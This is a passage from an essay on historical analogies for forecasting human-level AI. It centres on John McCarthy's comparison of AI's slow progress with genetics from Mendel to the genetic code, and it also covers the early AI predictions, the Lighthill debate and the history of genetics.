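# Historical analogies for AI progress: Mendel, the genetic code and other scientific timelines

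## Why AI researchers compared their field with older sciences

A historical analogy is an argument that a present development will go as a past one did because the two are alike in some respect. People have made many such arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to have machines do things that take intelligence in people. Most concern how long the field will need to reach human-level AI, a machine able to do the intellectual work people can do. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave the field its name, compared it with genetics. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in lectures in 1865, after years of crossing pea plants. Under these laws, parents pass on traits in separate units, each parent contributes one of its two copies, and the copies for different traits sort independently. In 1966, biologists completed the genetic code, the table of which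 three-letter units of DNA or RNA stand for which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. About a century separates the two, and McCarthy argued for decades that such slow progress was normal for a difficult science.

Defending slow progress is useful only if someone expected fast progress. The founders of AI had themselves expected it, and some had published predictions with dates.

### What the founders forecast

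In 1955 McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer meeting at Dartmouth College on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a single summer. The forum essay *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* argues that optimism was the reasonable reading of the evidence in 1955. Computers had already taken over calculation that people regarded as skilled work, and nobody yet knew that seeing and walking, which people do without effort, would be harder for a machine than chess. One reader disagreed, arguing that statisticians had worked on uncertainty for two centuries and that the founders could have learned from them how poorly pure logic copes with the real world.

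Two years later, Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, read a talk he had written with Allen Newell to operations researchers at a banquet in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

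The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) give Simon's reasons for his forecast. Simon believed that researchers now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving, which is how people use rules of thumb to solve vague problems that have no sure procedure. He could point to a program that told the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs of theorems, one that played fair checkers and one that composed in the style of Palestrina. He also warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". He was therefore extrapolating from a few early results, on the assumption that the next problems would be solved as the first ones had been. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years past its deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. *citation needed for your prediction about chess*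 (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an exchange of emails, records Simon's view a year after that match that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons.

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued from evolution instead. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that evolution had needed billions of years to produce a human baby but had spent only about a million of them on human forms. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. His guess for the date was 1978. Good was already arguing from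 a past interval, but the date does not follow from his argument. The evolutionary record may indicate which steps are harder, but not how fast engineers will complete them. Good hedged the date with "for what it is worth" and added that his expectations might be wrong.

People now often repeat these forecasts without their context. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He found that Good's predicted date moved later over time. In 1959 Good guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he was writing "c. 1994 ± 10", about fifteen years later than his central estimate in 1959.

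More broadly, Muehlhauser finds that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. They often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs on rough ground, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks that the 1960 essay as a whole holds up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI. Muehlhauser takes the context as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage depends on who is *relatively* better at a task, so a person who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage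 in something. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to replace all human workers by 1980, but it does not change his claim about what machines would be technically capable of.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation made up. The reporter had also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. Minsky had made a bold forecast in 1967, but over decades rather than years. He wrote that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

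### What other people expected

Several well-placed people were sceptical of AI at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, which Muehlhauser also quotes, McCarthy told John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's sceptical picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, properly programmed, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

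The best evidence of opinion beyond the field's best-known researchers is a 1972 poll, which Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, working in or close to the field, estimated how many years remained before a computing system would exhibit intelligence at adult human level. Michie published the answers only as a graph, but *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) has a table of what appear to be the same data. From that table, Muehlhauser calculates that 27% expected such a system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

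AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that Michie described almost nothing of the poll's method and that it is unclear who ran it. The page also says that almost all respondents expected a wait of more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27%. The mismatch probably comes from people who answered "20 years", since they can be counted with either the shorter or the longer estimates. The poll also dates from 1972, so it does not show what the same people thought in 1960, before the setbacks.

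According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, sixty-three people answered the 1972 survey, and their median choice was fifty years, or 2022. The main collection of published individual forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980. Judging early AI by Simon and Minsky therefore means relying on a few outspoken people.

### The disappointment

By then the field had already failed to keep some of its promises. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine translation of general scientific text existed and none was expected soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, programs loosely modelled on nerve cells, could not do certain things, and funding for that work almost disappeared. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) argued over the field's record in the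 *Lighthill Report*, and the British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

Historians differ on how bad the 1970s were. Nils Nilsson, who worked in AI throughout the period, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years because government and industry paid well for expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of a narrow task. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to middle 1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and that few experts still discussed it as a medium-term prospect. Research continued, but the field was under some suspicion. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that it had always been "on the border of respectability".

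Critics could now tell those who still believed in AI's long-range goal that the founders had had their ten or twenty years and that the approach was a dead end. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already likened AI in 1965 to alchemy, a pursuit that never reached its goal. Believers could not calculate how long the work would take, because nobody had a theory of how fast such research goes. When Michie introduced the poll, he conceded that an objective basis for prediction was "lacking at present", so he could only record opinions. In the older sciences, believers could at least point to completed lines of research with known start and end dates.

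### The argument and what it can support

The basic argument is that if one field took T years to get from a start point to an end point, a similar field may take about T years from its own start point.

With genetics as field A, T is 101 years, from 1865 to 1966. If AI began with the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, the same interval ends in 2057. If it began with a paper that Turing wrote in 1947, as Michie preferred, the interval ends in 2048. If nobody in AI has yet found anything comparable to Mendel's laws, the interval has not begun. The history of genetics cannot show which of these is right, so anyone who makes the comparison has to choose.

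People draw three different conclusions from arguments of this form, often without saying which one they mean. They need very different amounts of support.

The most modest argument for the comparison is that slow progress does not prove failure. If a critic claims that any field without success after twenty years is a dead end, a single field that took longer and then succeeded refutes the claim. How closely AI resembles genetics hardly matters to this argument. But failing fields are slow too, so the example gives no reason to think that AI will succeed.

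A much stronger conclusion is an estimate of about how much time remains. This requires that whatever set the pace in the old field also sets it in the new one, whether that is the number of people working, their money and instruments, or the ideas still missing. A single past case also can't show how much timelines vary. Someone who knows only that genetics took a century cannot tell whether similar efforts usually take 90 to 110 years or anything from ten to a thousand.

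Others conclude that nobody can know when human-level AI will arrive. This argument needs a past case in which well-informed people could not have foreseen at the start how long the work would take. Shannon made a small argument of this kind in 1963, when he remarked that prophets extrapolate from past trends and so predict faster trains but overlook the aeroplane. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that people would work in partnership with computers for about fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, and added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". By 1977 McCarthy was giving reporters a range of five to 500 years. Such ranges count against Simon's prediction of ten years, and equally against anyone who is sure that human-level AI is centuries away.

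The last two conclusions conflict. If the history of genetics shows that nobody can date a discovery in advance, then its hundred years can't be used to estimate how long AI will take. Using them as an estimate assumes that the date is at least partly predictable. A speaker who says only that "genetics took a century" may mean any of the three conclusions, and a listener can easily accept the modest one but end up believing the strong one.

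### Some terms for forecasting from past cases

Analogies are one way to predict from how earlier cases turned out. Forecasters use a few terms for this kind of prediction. A simple example is enough to explain them: a student wondering when she will finish her thesis.

A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens or how long it usually takes. For the student, it might be all the earlier theses in her department.

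A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, an outcome occurred within that class. If six in ten of those theses took more than five years, the base rate for taking more than five years is 60%.

Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the case at hand. The student does this when she starts from the 60% instead of adding up the months in her own chapter plan. A historical analogy is an outside view based on a single similar case. In 1957, Simon reasoned from the details of his own case, the programs he and his colleagues already had. An outside view would have needed a reference class, or set of similar cases, and it was not obvious what belonged in one for a field that was a year or two old.

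A *selection effect* is the distortion that arises when people remember and compare only some cases, such as the successes or the famous ones. If a university department keeps records only of finished theses, any average it calculates from them leaves out the students who gave up. Muehlhauser suspects a similar effect in the collected AI forecasts. Of the 65 in the collection he examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers contain no forecast, and he thinks doubters may have had less reason to write one down. Comparisons with past sciences can be distorted in the same way, because only a science that reached its end point has an interval to measure.

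## McCarthy's comparison of AI with genetics

In 1973 John McCarthy ran the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, funded largely by ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He had invented Lisp, the language used for most AI programs, and had won the Turing Award in 1971. His earliest dated comparisons of AI with genetics come from May and June 1973, in a memo about American support for AI and in notes for a debate about a British report. Both times he was defending the field to people who might stop funding it, which may be why he mostly used genetics to excuse slow progress and hardly ever to suggest when the field might succeed.

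### Lighthill's case

James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his research on fluid motion, wrote the British report. Brian Flowers, then head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked him to review AI to help the council decide which funding requests to grant. Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1974) set out the report's argument before answering it.

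Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, which he approved of in principle. Category C was the study of the brain and nervous system, including computer models of them. He put category B between these and called it both "building robots" and a "bridge" to the other two. He thought it obvious that B was worth doing only insofar as it contributed to A or C, and he found it had contributed to neither.

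He also listed disappointments. Conventional engineers had been more successful than AI researchers with automatic landing systems for aircraft. Programs that proved theorems, interpreted mass spectra or played games did well only if people first put in detailed knowledge of the subject. Chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. General-purpose methods ran into the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If a chess player has thirty options at each move, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves and 729 million of six. A program that searches through sequences may therefore solve small problems but be useless on slightly larger ones.

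Most of this criticism did not depend on how many years had passed. The combinatorial explosion was a reason to think that the methods of the time would never reach human level, however long people worked on them, and the example of a slow science that eventually succeeded does not address that. The complaint about slowness was also reasonable, since some researchers had published deadlines and missed them.

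McCarthy conceded that AI's practical contributions, though significant, were "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas, and that its contributions to neurophysiology were small and mostly negative. He claimed more for psychology, where AI had encouraged researchers to attribute complex internal data structures to people and animals. He replied that existing landing systems could rely on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, but that an aircraft would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight and land on it among cows and potholes. He also replied that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics were devices for reducing it. Recognising the problem did not mean that they could solve it, so Lighthill seems to have had the better argument on this point.

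McCarthy's main objection was that the three categories left out what he considered AI's real scientific work, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving independently of both applications and brains. Choosing a chess move, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If this study of problem solving and information is a subject in its own right, it may be worth pursuing even though it had not helped engineers or physiologists by 1972. McCarthy used genetics as an example of a science that had started with seemingly unimportant experiments.

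### Fruit flies and elephants

The archive page *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, 2017) dates Lighthill's report to July 1972 and the BBC's televised debate to June 1973. Lighthill appeared with McCarthy, Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied perception, and Donald Michie, who had built up AI research in Britain. McCarthy's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), a computer file dated 22 June, contains his notes for what he planned to say. He may have said something different in the debate.

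The notes begin with the same objection about intellectual mechanisms and then list remarks to use against Lighthill. The first is that chess is the drosophila of artificial intelligence, a saying McCarthy credited to the Soviet computer scientist Kronrod. The second is the question "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?"

Geneticists bred Drosophila, the fruit fly, by the million because a new generation takes about two weeks and the flies cost almost nothing to keep. An elephant carries a single calf for nearly two years, so a geneticist who insisted on working with elephants would learn very little in a lifetime, even though elephants are more valuable than flies. McCarthy argued that chess need not be useful, because researchers could use it to learn about mechanisms that would also matter elsewhere. This was a good reply to someone who judged chess programs as a form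 of automation. In the review, McCarthy gave an example of what researchers had learned from chess programs. The first programmers had assumed, as Lighthill still did, that a program's skill depended mainly on how it scored positions, but experiments showed that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered more.

The elephant question is an argument about how to choose experiments, not about how long a science takes. It holds only if researchers use chess as geneticists used flies, and McCarthy thought many did not. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes this without explaining how the program works. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the scores of computer chess tournaments without explaining why a program had missed the right move, though researchers could have looked inside the program to find out.

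Two other remarks in the debate outline do concern time, but neither mentions genetics. McCarthy wrote that chess programs played only as well as good amateurs after 25 years, and that this was not necessarily disappointing. He also wrote that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and asked why anyone should say that the field had failed "after 25 years". Here he makes the modest claim that slow progress does not prove failure, and he gives no example to support it.

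In 1890, 25 years after Mendel's lectures, hardly any biologist knew of his laws, and a reviewer would have had little reason to fund more work on peas. McCarthy's figure of 25 years also depends on when AI is taken to have begun. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled getting the idea of AI from a symposium on the brain that he attended in 1948, 25 years before the debate. Counted from the Dartmouth meeting, the field was only 17 years old.

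### "No worse" than genetics before DNA

McCarthy's sentence comparing the *pace* of the two fields is in his memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), in a file dated six weeks before the debate notes. He wrote the memo for a meeting about ARPA's support for AI, and argued that any funding policy would disappoint if it ignored the actual state of the science.

McCarthy began with the long-range goal, writing that it would ultimately be possible to make machines that can do any intellectual task people can, because intelligence is a mechanism, and people can understand mechanisms and put them on a computer. He added that the evidence for this had not changed appreciably in twenty years. His confidence therefore did not come from the field's recent results, and slow results could do little to reduce it.

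McCarthy called progress in the theory of AI "disappointingly slow", but considered the situation "no worse than in other slow scientific fields". His examples were genetics before the DNA breakthrough, embryology, and the high-energy physics of his own day.

McCarthy gave no number of years and did not mention Mendel. Of the three fields, he presented only genetics as having had its breakthrough. He cited the other two simply because they were slow and respectable, so the list is in effect an argument that ARPA should hold AI to normal scientific standards and not demand more of it than people demand of embryology. The list can't establish that AI will succeed, because two of the three fields had not yet had their breakthroughs, and it gives no basis for estimating how long success would take.

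McCarthy made a second, less noticed comparison with genetics in the same memo. To give readers a sense of how hard it is to understand intelligence, he compared the problem to making an artificial animal out of DNA, with properties specified in advance and inherited by its offspring. He stressed that the two problems were not especially related and that he was comparing only their difficulty.

By 1973, 108 years after Mendel's work and seven years after the genetic code was completed, biologists still could not make such an animal. If human-level AI is as hard as that, its counterpart in the history of genetics comes after the completion of the code, more than 108 years after Mendel. Anyone who uses the century from Mendel to the code to estimate how long AI will take is comparing building a machine with reading a code, which is an easier goal than the one McCarthy used.

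McCarthy concluded from this that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a development programme with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence, as he wrote, "in a specific time". Such a programme could not produce machine vision as good as a person's or an ape's either, though it could probably produce useful vision for industry, cars and the military. His advice to a funder would be to set deadlines for the narrow applications and pay for open-ended research on the rest. McCarthy was already arguing that nobody could give a date for high machine intelligence, alongside his claim that slow progress is normal.

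In the memo, McCarthy also explains AI's slow progress in a way that fits badly with the comparison. He mainly blamed "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas", which had kept people who wanted to do theory from working on the right problems. He wanted them to separate the question of what a machine must know about the world from the question of how it should search for a solution, and to concentrate on the first. He had been proposing this since 1959 and regretted that he had convinced few others. But if progress was slow because his colleagues had ignored his advice, the delay was avoidable, and the pace of genetics is no guide to how fast AI would progress once they followed it.

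McCarthy kept the genetics sentence word for word in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), a revised version of the memo. His changes elsewhere were small and made the text slightly more hopeful. He now wrote that the evidence had not changed "a great deal", and added that researchers had had considerable success in implementing the mechanisms they understood. He also changed "high intelligence" to "high general intelligence", perhaps because expert systems and similar programs were becoming good at single tasks. In a new final paragraph, he wrote that several other special applications had come within range of cost-effective development.

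### Refusing to set a deadline

In his review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy wrote that master-level chess would probably have to wait until people could give programs general patterns of position easily and flexibly. He did not see how to set a date by which they must solve that problem "in order to avoid disappointment in the field". His point is fair, because a critic who says that 25 years is too long should be able to say how long would have been acceptable, and why.

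McCarthy had nevertheless bet £250 on progress in computer chess. He wrote that he would lose if programs were still at the level of an experienced amateur in 1978, and that he would then be disappointed but "not extremely surprised". He lost when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program that year. The bet shows that McCarthy did not think AI was entirely unpredictable. He was willing to name a year for a narrow task with a clear test, although he was too optimistic.

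The review also tries to explain why other people's predictions failed. McCarthy wrote that every so often a researcher invents a general scheme, such as Newell and Simon's GPS, that is supposed to handle any problem once someone supplies the relevant knowledge. Belief in such schemes had led to published predictions with dates. If the inventors had been right, "the goals might have been achieved", but they were mistaken. He thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually, and that it would be a relief to everyone else if inventors expressed their hopes more cautiously in the meantime.

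McCarthy's comparison explains the early forecasts better than the claim that forecasters misjudged the speed of research. Simon's ten-year forecast depended on whether he already had the main ideas. Nobody could tell whether he did from the pace of research, because work on an inadequate scheme may go well for years before it stops.

McCarthy ended by comparing AI with other sciences. He wrote that AI had been only moderately successful and that its rate of solid progress was "perhaps greater than most social sciences and less than many physical sciences". He added that this was perhaps to be expected, given the difficulty of the problem. He gave no measure of progress for any of these sciences, so readers can't check the ranking. He didn't mention genetics in this comparison or imply any date. The tone is notably modest for a reply to a hostile report, and the passage is hard to read as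 a promise of imminent progress.

### The interview of 1984

By the summer of 1984, investors had replaced government reviewers as the people with strong views on how quickly AI would progress. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984), the opening chapter of a book on AI, describes that year's convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. Companies were selling expert systems in the exhibition hall. In its brochure, one company announced "We've built a better brain" and promised that the product would never get sick, resign or retire early. McCarthy sat amid the noise with his head on his hands and told Johnson, a journalist, that progress in AI was slow.

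McCarthy said that progress in AI had been slower than he had hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". He had not thought that the problems were almost solved. He said that somebody might have a brilliant idea any day, and that possibly "all we lack is one Einstein". He called AI "one of the difficult sciences like genetics", and said it was "conceivable that it could take just as long" to understand it fully.

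This is the closest of McCarthy's documented statements to an estimate, because he was applying the length of one field's history to the other. It is a weak estimate, since he said "conceivable" without giving a probability and had allowed a few sentences earlier for a breakthrough at any moment. At most, it implies that he would not have been surprised if AI took as long as genetics.

McCarthy did not say how long genetics had taken. In the next paragraph of the chapter, Johnson puts the interval at about a century, from Mendel's first experiments on peas to James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of DNA's double-helical structure. Johnson also wrote the remark that thinking machines might come "perhaps decades or a century hence". Both statements are outside the quotation marks, but a reader can easily take them as McCarthy's own forecast.

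McCarthy's claim to have expected slow progress deserves some doubt. He later told the Computer History Museum that his hopes for the summer at Dartmouth had been "very much over optimistic". In his 2006 retrospective essay, *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he wrote that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI there. Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy also cites him as a possible example of the early researchers who thought a couple of decades might be enough to achieve human-level AI, based on a claim the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988 about the founding of McCarthy's Stanford project in 1963.

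None of this directly contradicts the 1984 statement, since McCarthy could have hoped for a quick result without expecting one. It does suggest that he took up the genetics comparison after his early hopes had failed, and a sceptic may reasonably distrust a timetable that someone adopts after missing an earlier one. But he kept saying much the same thing when AI was fashionable and investors would have preferred to hear something else. His 1984 statement to Johnson was also close to what he had written about ARPA's funding in 1973, which counts against the suspicion that he only wanted to protect his grants.

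### Five years or 500

By 1977, between the memo and the interview, McCarthy was giving reporters a range of five to 500 years for human-level AI. He reasoned that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems and that at least one stroke of genius was needed. Human-level AI might follow within a few years of that, or it might need a long series of further discoveries.

McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years, counted from 1977, runs from 1982 to 2477. It is so wide that it could hardly turn out wrong, and it is useless for planning. McCarthy used it to say that the date depended on events nobody could schedule.

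In slides for a talk 27 years later, McCarthy (2004) gave the same answer to the question of when human-level AI would arrive: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." This is strange for an ordinary estimate of the time remaining, which should shrink as time passes.

An unchanged range makes sense if the result depends on a single idea that is equally likely to occur to someone in any year. If the chance is 2% a year, the average wait is fifty years, and after 27 years without success it is still fifty, because the failed years have brought the idea no closer. If the genetics comparison is read as an estimate, the remaining time shrinks instead. A century that began with the Dartmouth meeting and ends in 2057 had 80 years left in 1977 and 53 in 2004. McCarthy never chose between these two views. In Austin he used both within about a minute, first saying that AI lacked its Einstein and then comparing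 it with genetics.

His later statements are mostly of the first kind. In a lecture draft, *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that the long-range goal still required major conceptual advances and was "probably far off". In 2007, he told the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who interviewed him at the Computer History Museum, that human-level AI was quite likely to be "a long term proposition". He said that it needed new ideas and that nobody knows when someone will have one. Maybe it would happen soon, he said, "and maybe it won't". Logic and neural networks had each raised expectations of quick success and then disappointed them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was forecasting rapid success at the time, but McCarthy thought Kurzweil's chapter on AI was mainly a list of demonstrations.

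### Mendel by name

McCarthy also defended AI's slow progress without comparing it to genetics. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, the abstract of a talk from the 1990s, he wrote that it was "not surprising" that human-level AI had proved difficult and progress had been slow. He was more worried that impatience was leading people to redefine the field and leave the hard parts of each task to humans.

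In *AI will be simple*, a short recorded talk, McCarthy drew a different analogy, from the history of logic. He imagined that AI might take 200 years, and said the hardest part of the eventual textbook to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. Gottfried Leibniz invented binary numbers, but George Boole developed propositional logic, the rules for combining whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", only 150 years later, though it looks like a much simpler step. Boole did not find predicate logic, which can also express facts about individual things. McCarthy put this down to how badly people observe their own mental processes.

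The comparison with logic suits McCarthy's views better than the one with genetics. Geneticists had to wait for better microscopes and much of modern chemistry, whereas Leibniz already had everything he needed for propositional logic except the idea. If AI is like logic, it may need only one new idea, which could come at any time, so we can infer very little about how many years remain from how many have already been spent.

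McCarthy's full comparison, including both Mendel's name and the century, appears in slides from 2006. Under the heading "Excuses", he listed the 100 years from Mendel to the genetic code alongside a lack of talent and a lack of money. The heading presents the century as an explanation for past delay, not as a forecast. The other two items weaken even that explanation. If a shortage of money or talent held AI back, the speed of progress depends on how much of each the field gets, and there is no reason to expect a field with more of both to move at the pace of genetics.

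The documented comparison is McCarthy's, though other researchers may have made it in conversation. Michie, who was on McCarthy's side in the 1973 debate, would have been better qualified to make it because he was a geneticist before he turned to AI, as the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* recounts.

McCarthy and Johnson also ended the century at different discoveries. McCarthy's slide ends with the genetic code, and Johnson's paragraph with the double helix of 1953. The double helix came 88 years after Mendel's lectures, so counting the same interval from the Dartmouth meeting gives 2044, rather than the 2057 given by the genetic code. Either interval could be called "a century", but anyone using the analogy to predict a date has to decide which discovery in genetics corresponds to human-level AI.

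## What happened between Mendel and the genetic code

Genetics advanced very unevenly over the hundred years that McCarthy offered as an excuse for AI's slow progress. For most of that time nobody was trying to read a genetic code, because nobody knew there was one. Hardly anybody used Mendel's results for 35 years after his 1865 lectures, until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Biologists found the structure of DNA 53 years later, and completed the code table only 13 years after that.

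### Mendel's peas

In 1837 sheep breeders in Moravia, now part of the Czech Republic, met to discuss how to produce more wool. The abbot of the monastery at Brno told them that instead of discussing breeding methods, they should be asking "what is inherited and how?" In *Life's Greatest Secret*, Cobb (2015) presents Mendel, a monk at the same monastery, as the person who completed the research the abbot had encouraged.

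Mendel crossed pea plants that differed in a single trait, such as yellow or green peas, and counted the offspring. The hybrids all had yellow peas, but when they fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had green ones. Mendel supposed that a hybrid makes two kinds of germ cell in equal numbers, one carrying the factor for yellow and the other the factor for green. A plant has green peas only if it gets the green factor from both germ cells, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ = ¼.

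Mendel needed little equipment. Catcheside (1966), in *The Centenary of Mendel*, lists a garden of 35 by 7 metres, a few varieties of pea, some forceps, and bags to keep insects off the flowers. Mendel did depend on one recent discovery, because his arithmetic works only if a single pollen cell joins a single egg cell. Microscopists had begun to show this only in the previous few decades, and Darwin still thought an egg needed more than one sperm.

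The statistician Ronald Fisher later concluded that Mendel must have known what proportions to expect before he did the experiments. Mendel's figures fit the theory so well that chance would produce an equal or better fit only once in 8,000 trials. Catcheside doubts that anyone cheated, and suggests that Mendel or his assistants may have discarded doubtful plants or stopped counting when the proportions looked good. If Fisher was right, genetics began with a simple idea that Mendel worked out before he tested it.

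### The 35 years of neglect

Several publications mentioned Mendel's 1866 paper over the next 34 years, but nobody understood its main point, according to *Johann Gregor Mendel*. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* notes that others have vigorously disputed the familiar explanation that Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) was taking up everyone's attention. It lists alternatives: few copies of the paper circulated, Mendel stopped his research after he became abbot, and botanists failed to see why it mattered. Catcheside adds that Mendel had no authority as a biologist, and that biologists of the time used no mathematics beyond measurement, so his ratios must have looked eccentric. Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, think the reason is still unknown.

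Gayon (2016), in *From Mendel to epigenetics*, disputes an assumption behind all of these explanations, that Mendel had offered his contemporaries a theory of heredity. Gayon argues that Mendel was looking for a law of how plant hybrids develop, and that his formulas lack the idea that each individual carries exactly two versions of every hereditary element. Mendel's next experiments fit this reading. According to *Mendel's controlled pollination experiments in Mirabilis jalapa*, he began crossing hawkweeds and other plants in 1866, mainly to explore whether hybrids that breed true could become new species. Hawkweeds were an unlucky choice because, as Catcheside points out, they do not reproduce sexually. However, van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, trace his interest in inheritance to plant breeding, where the practical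 question is what passes from parent to offspring.

Gayon is probably right about what Mendel set out to do, but that explains only part of why the paper was neglected. When Carl Correns, one of the three rediscoverers, read it, he recognised "exactly the same explanation" as his own, "as far as that was possible in 1866". A reader with the right background could therefore find the theory in the paper, but hardly anyone had that background in the 1860s. Most of the basic work on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that a cell copies before it divides, dates from 1882 to 1885, around the time of Mendel's death in 1884.

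The dispute affects how long it took to get from the start of genetics to the genetic code. Gayon considers several starting dates, including 1866, 1900, 1902, when William Bateson showed that Mendel's first law also held for animals and connected it with heredity in general, and 1906, when Bateson publicly proposed the name "genetics". He concludes that no date is definitive. Counting from 1900, the code took 66 years instead of 101.

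The apparently independent rediscovery of Mendel's results is another reason to prefer 1900, whatever Mendel meant. Correns, Hugo de Vries and Erich von Tschermak all insisted that they had read Mendel only after doing their own experiments. People have doubted de Vries's account, but if even one of the three was telling the truth, genetics would probably have started at about the same time without Mendel. In that case, his lectures were an isolated early discovery, and the 35 years after them were not spent working on the problem.

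### Genes get an address

In 1902 Walter Sutton, a doctoral student in New York, suggested that chromosomes carry Mendel's factors. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the pairs separate when germ cells form, just as Mendel's factors do. Many geneticists resisted the idea, and Bateson never accepted it. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, denied that a gene was a physical particle.

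Thomas Hunt Morgan had also been sceptical of the new genetics. He was about to give up his work on fruit flies in 1910 when he found one with white eyes instead of red. By 1912 he had shown that the gene responsible was on the X chromosome, one of the two that determine sex. He and his students then worked out how to map genes without seeing them. When germ cells form, the two chromosomes of a pair exchange pieces, so two genes on the same chromosome sometimes end up on different chromosomes. This happens more often when the genes are farther apart. If one pair of genes separates in 1% of offspring and another pair in 10%, the second pair lies roughly ten times as far apart. By comparing many pairs, Morgan's group drew the first gene maps in the 1910s and found that genes lie in a line.

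These maps showed where a gene was but not what it was made of, and many geneticists did not mind. In his 1933 Nobel lecture, which Cobb quotes, Morgan said there was no consensus on whether genes were "real or purely fictitious", and that this did not make "the slightest difference" to genetic experiments. Breeding experiments do come out the same either way, but this attitude meant that few geneticists were working on what genes are made of, the question that led to DNA.

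More of them wanted to know what genes *do*. The British physician Archibald Garrod had proposed an answer in 1909. He studied patients with inherited disorders whose bodies could not break down certain substances, and inferred that each patient lacked one particular enzyme, a protein that speeds up one chemical reaction. On this view, a normal gene is responsible for one enzyme. According to Catcheside, biologists ignored this idea for more than thirty years, although by then genetics had professors, journals and international congresses. The lack of an established field therefore does not fully explain why Mendel's work was neglected.

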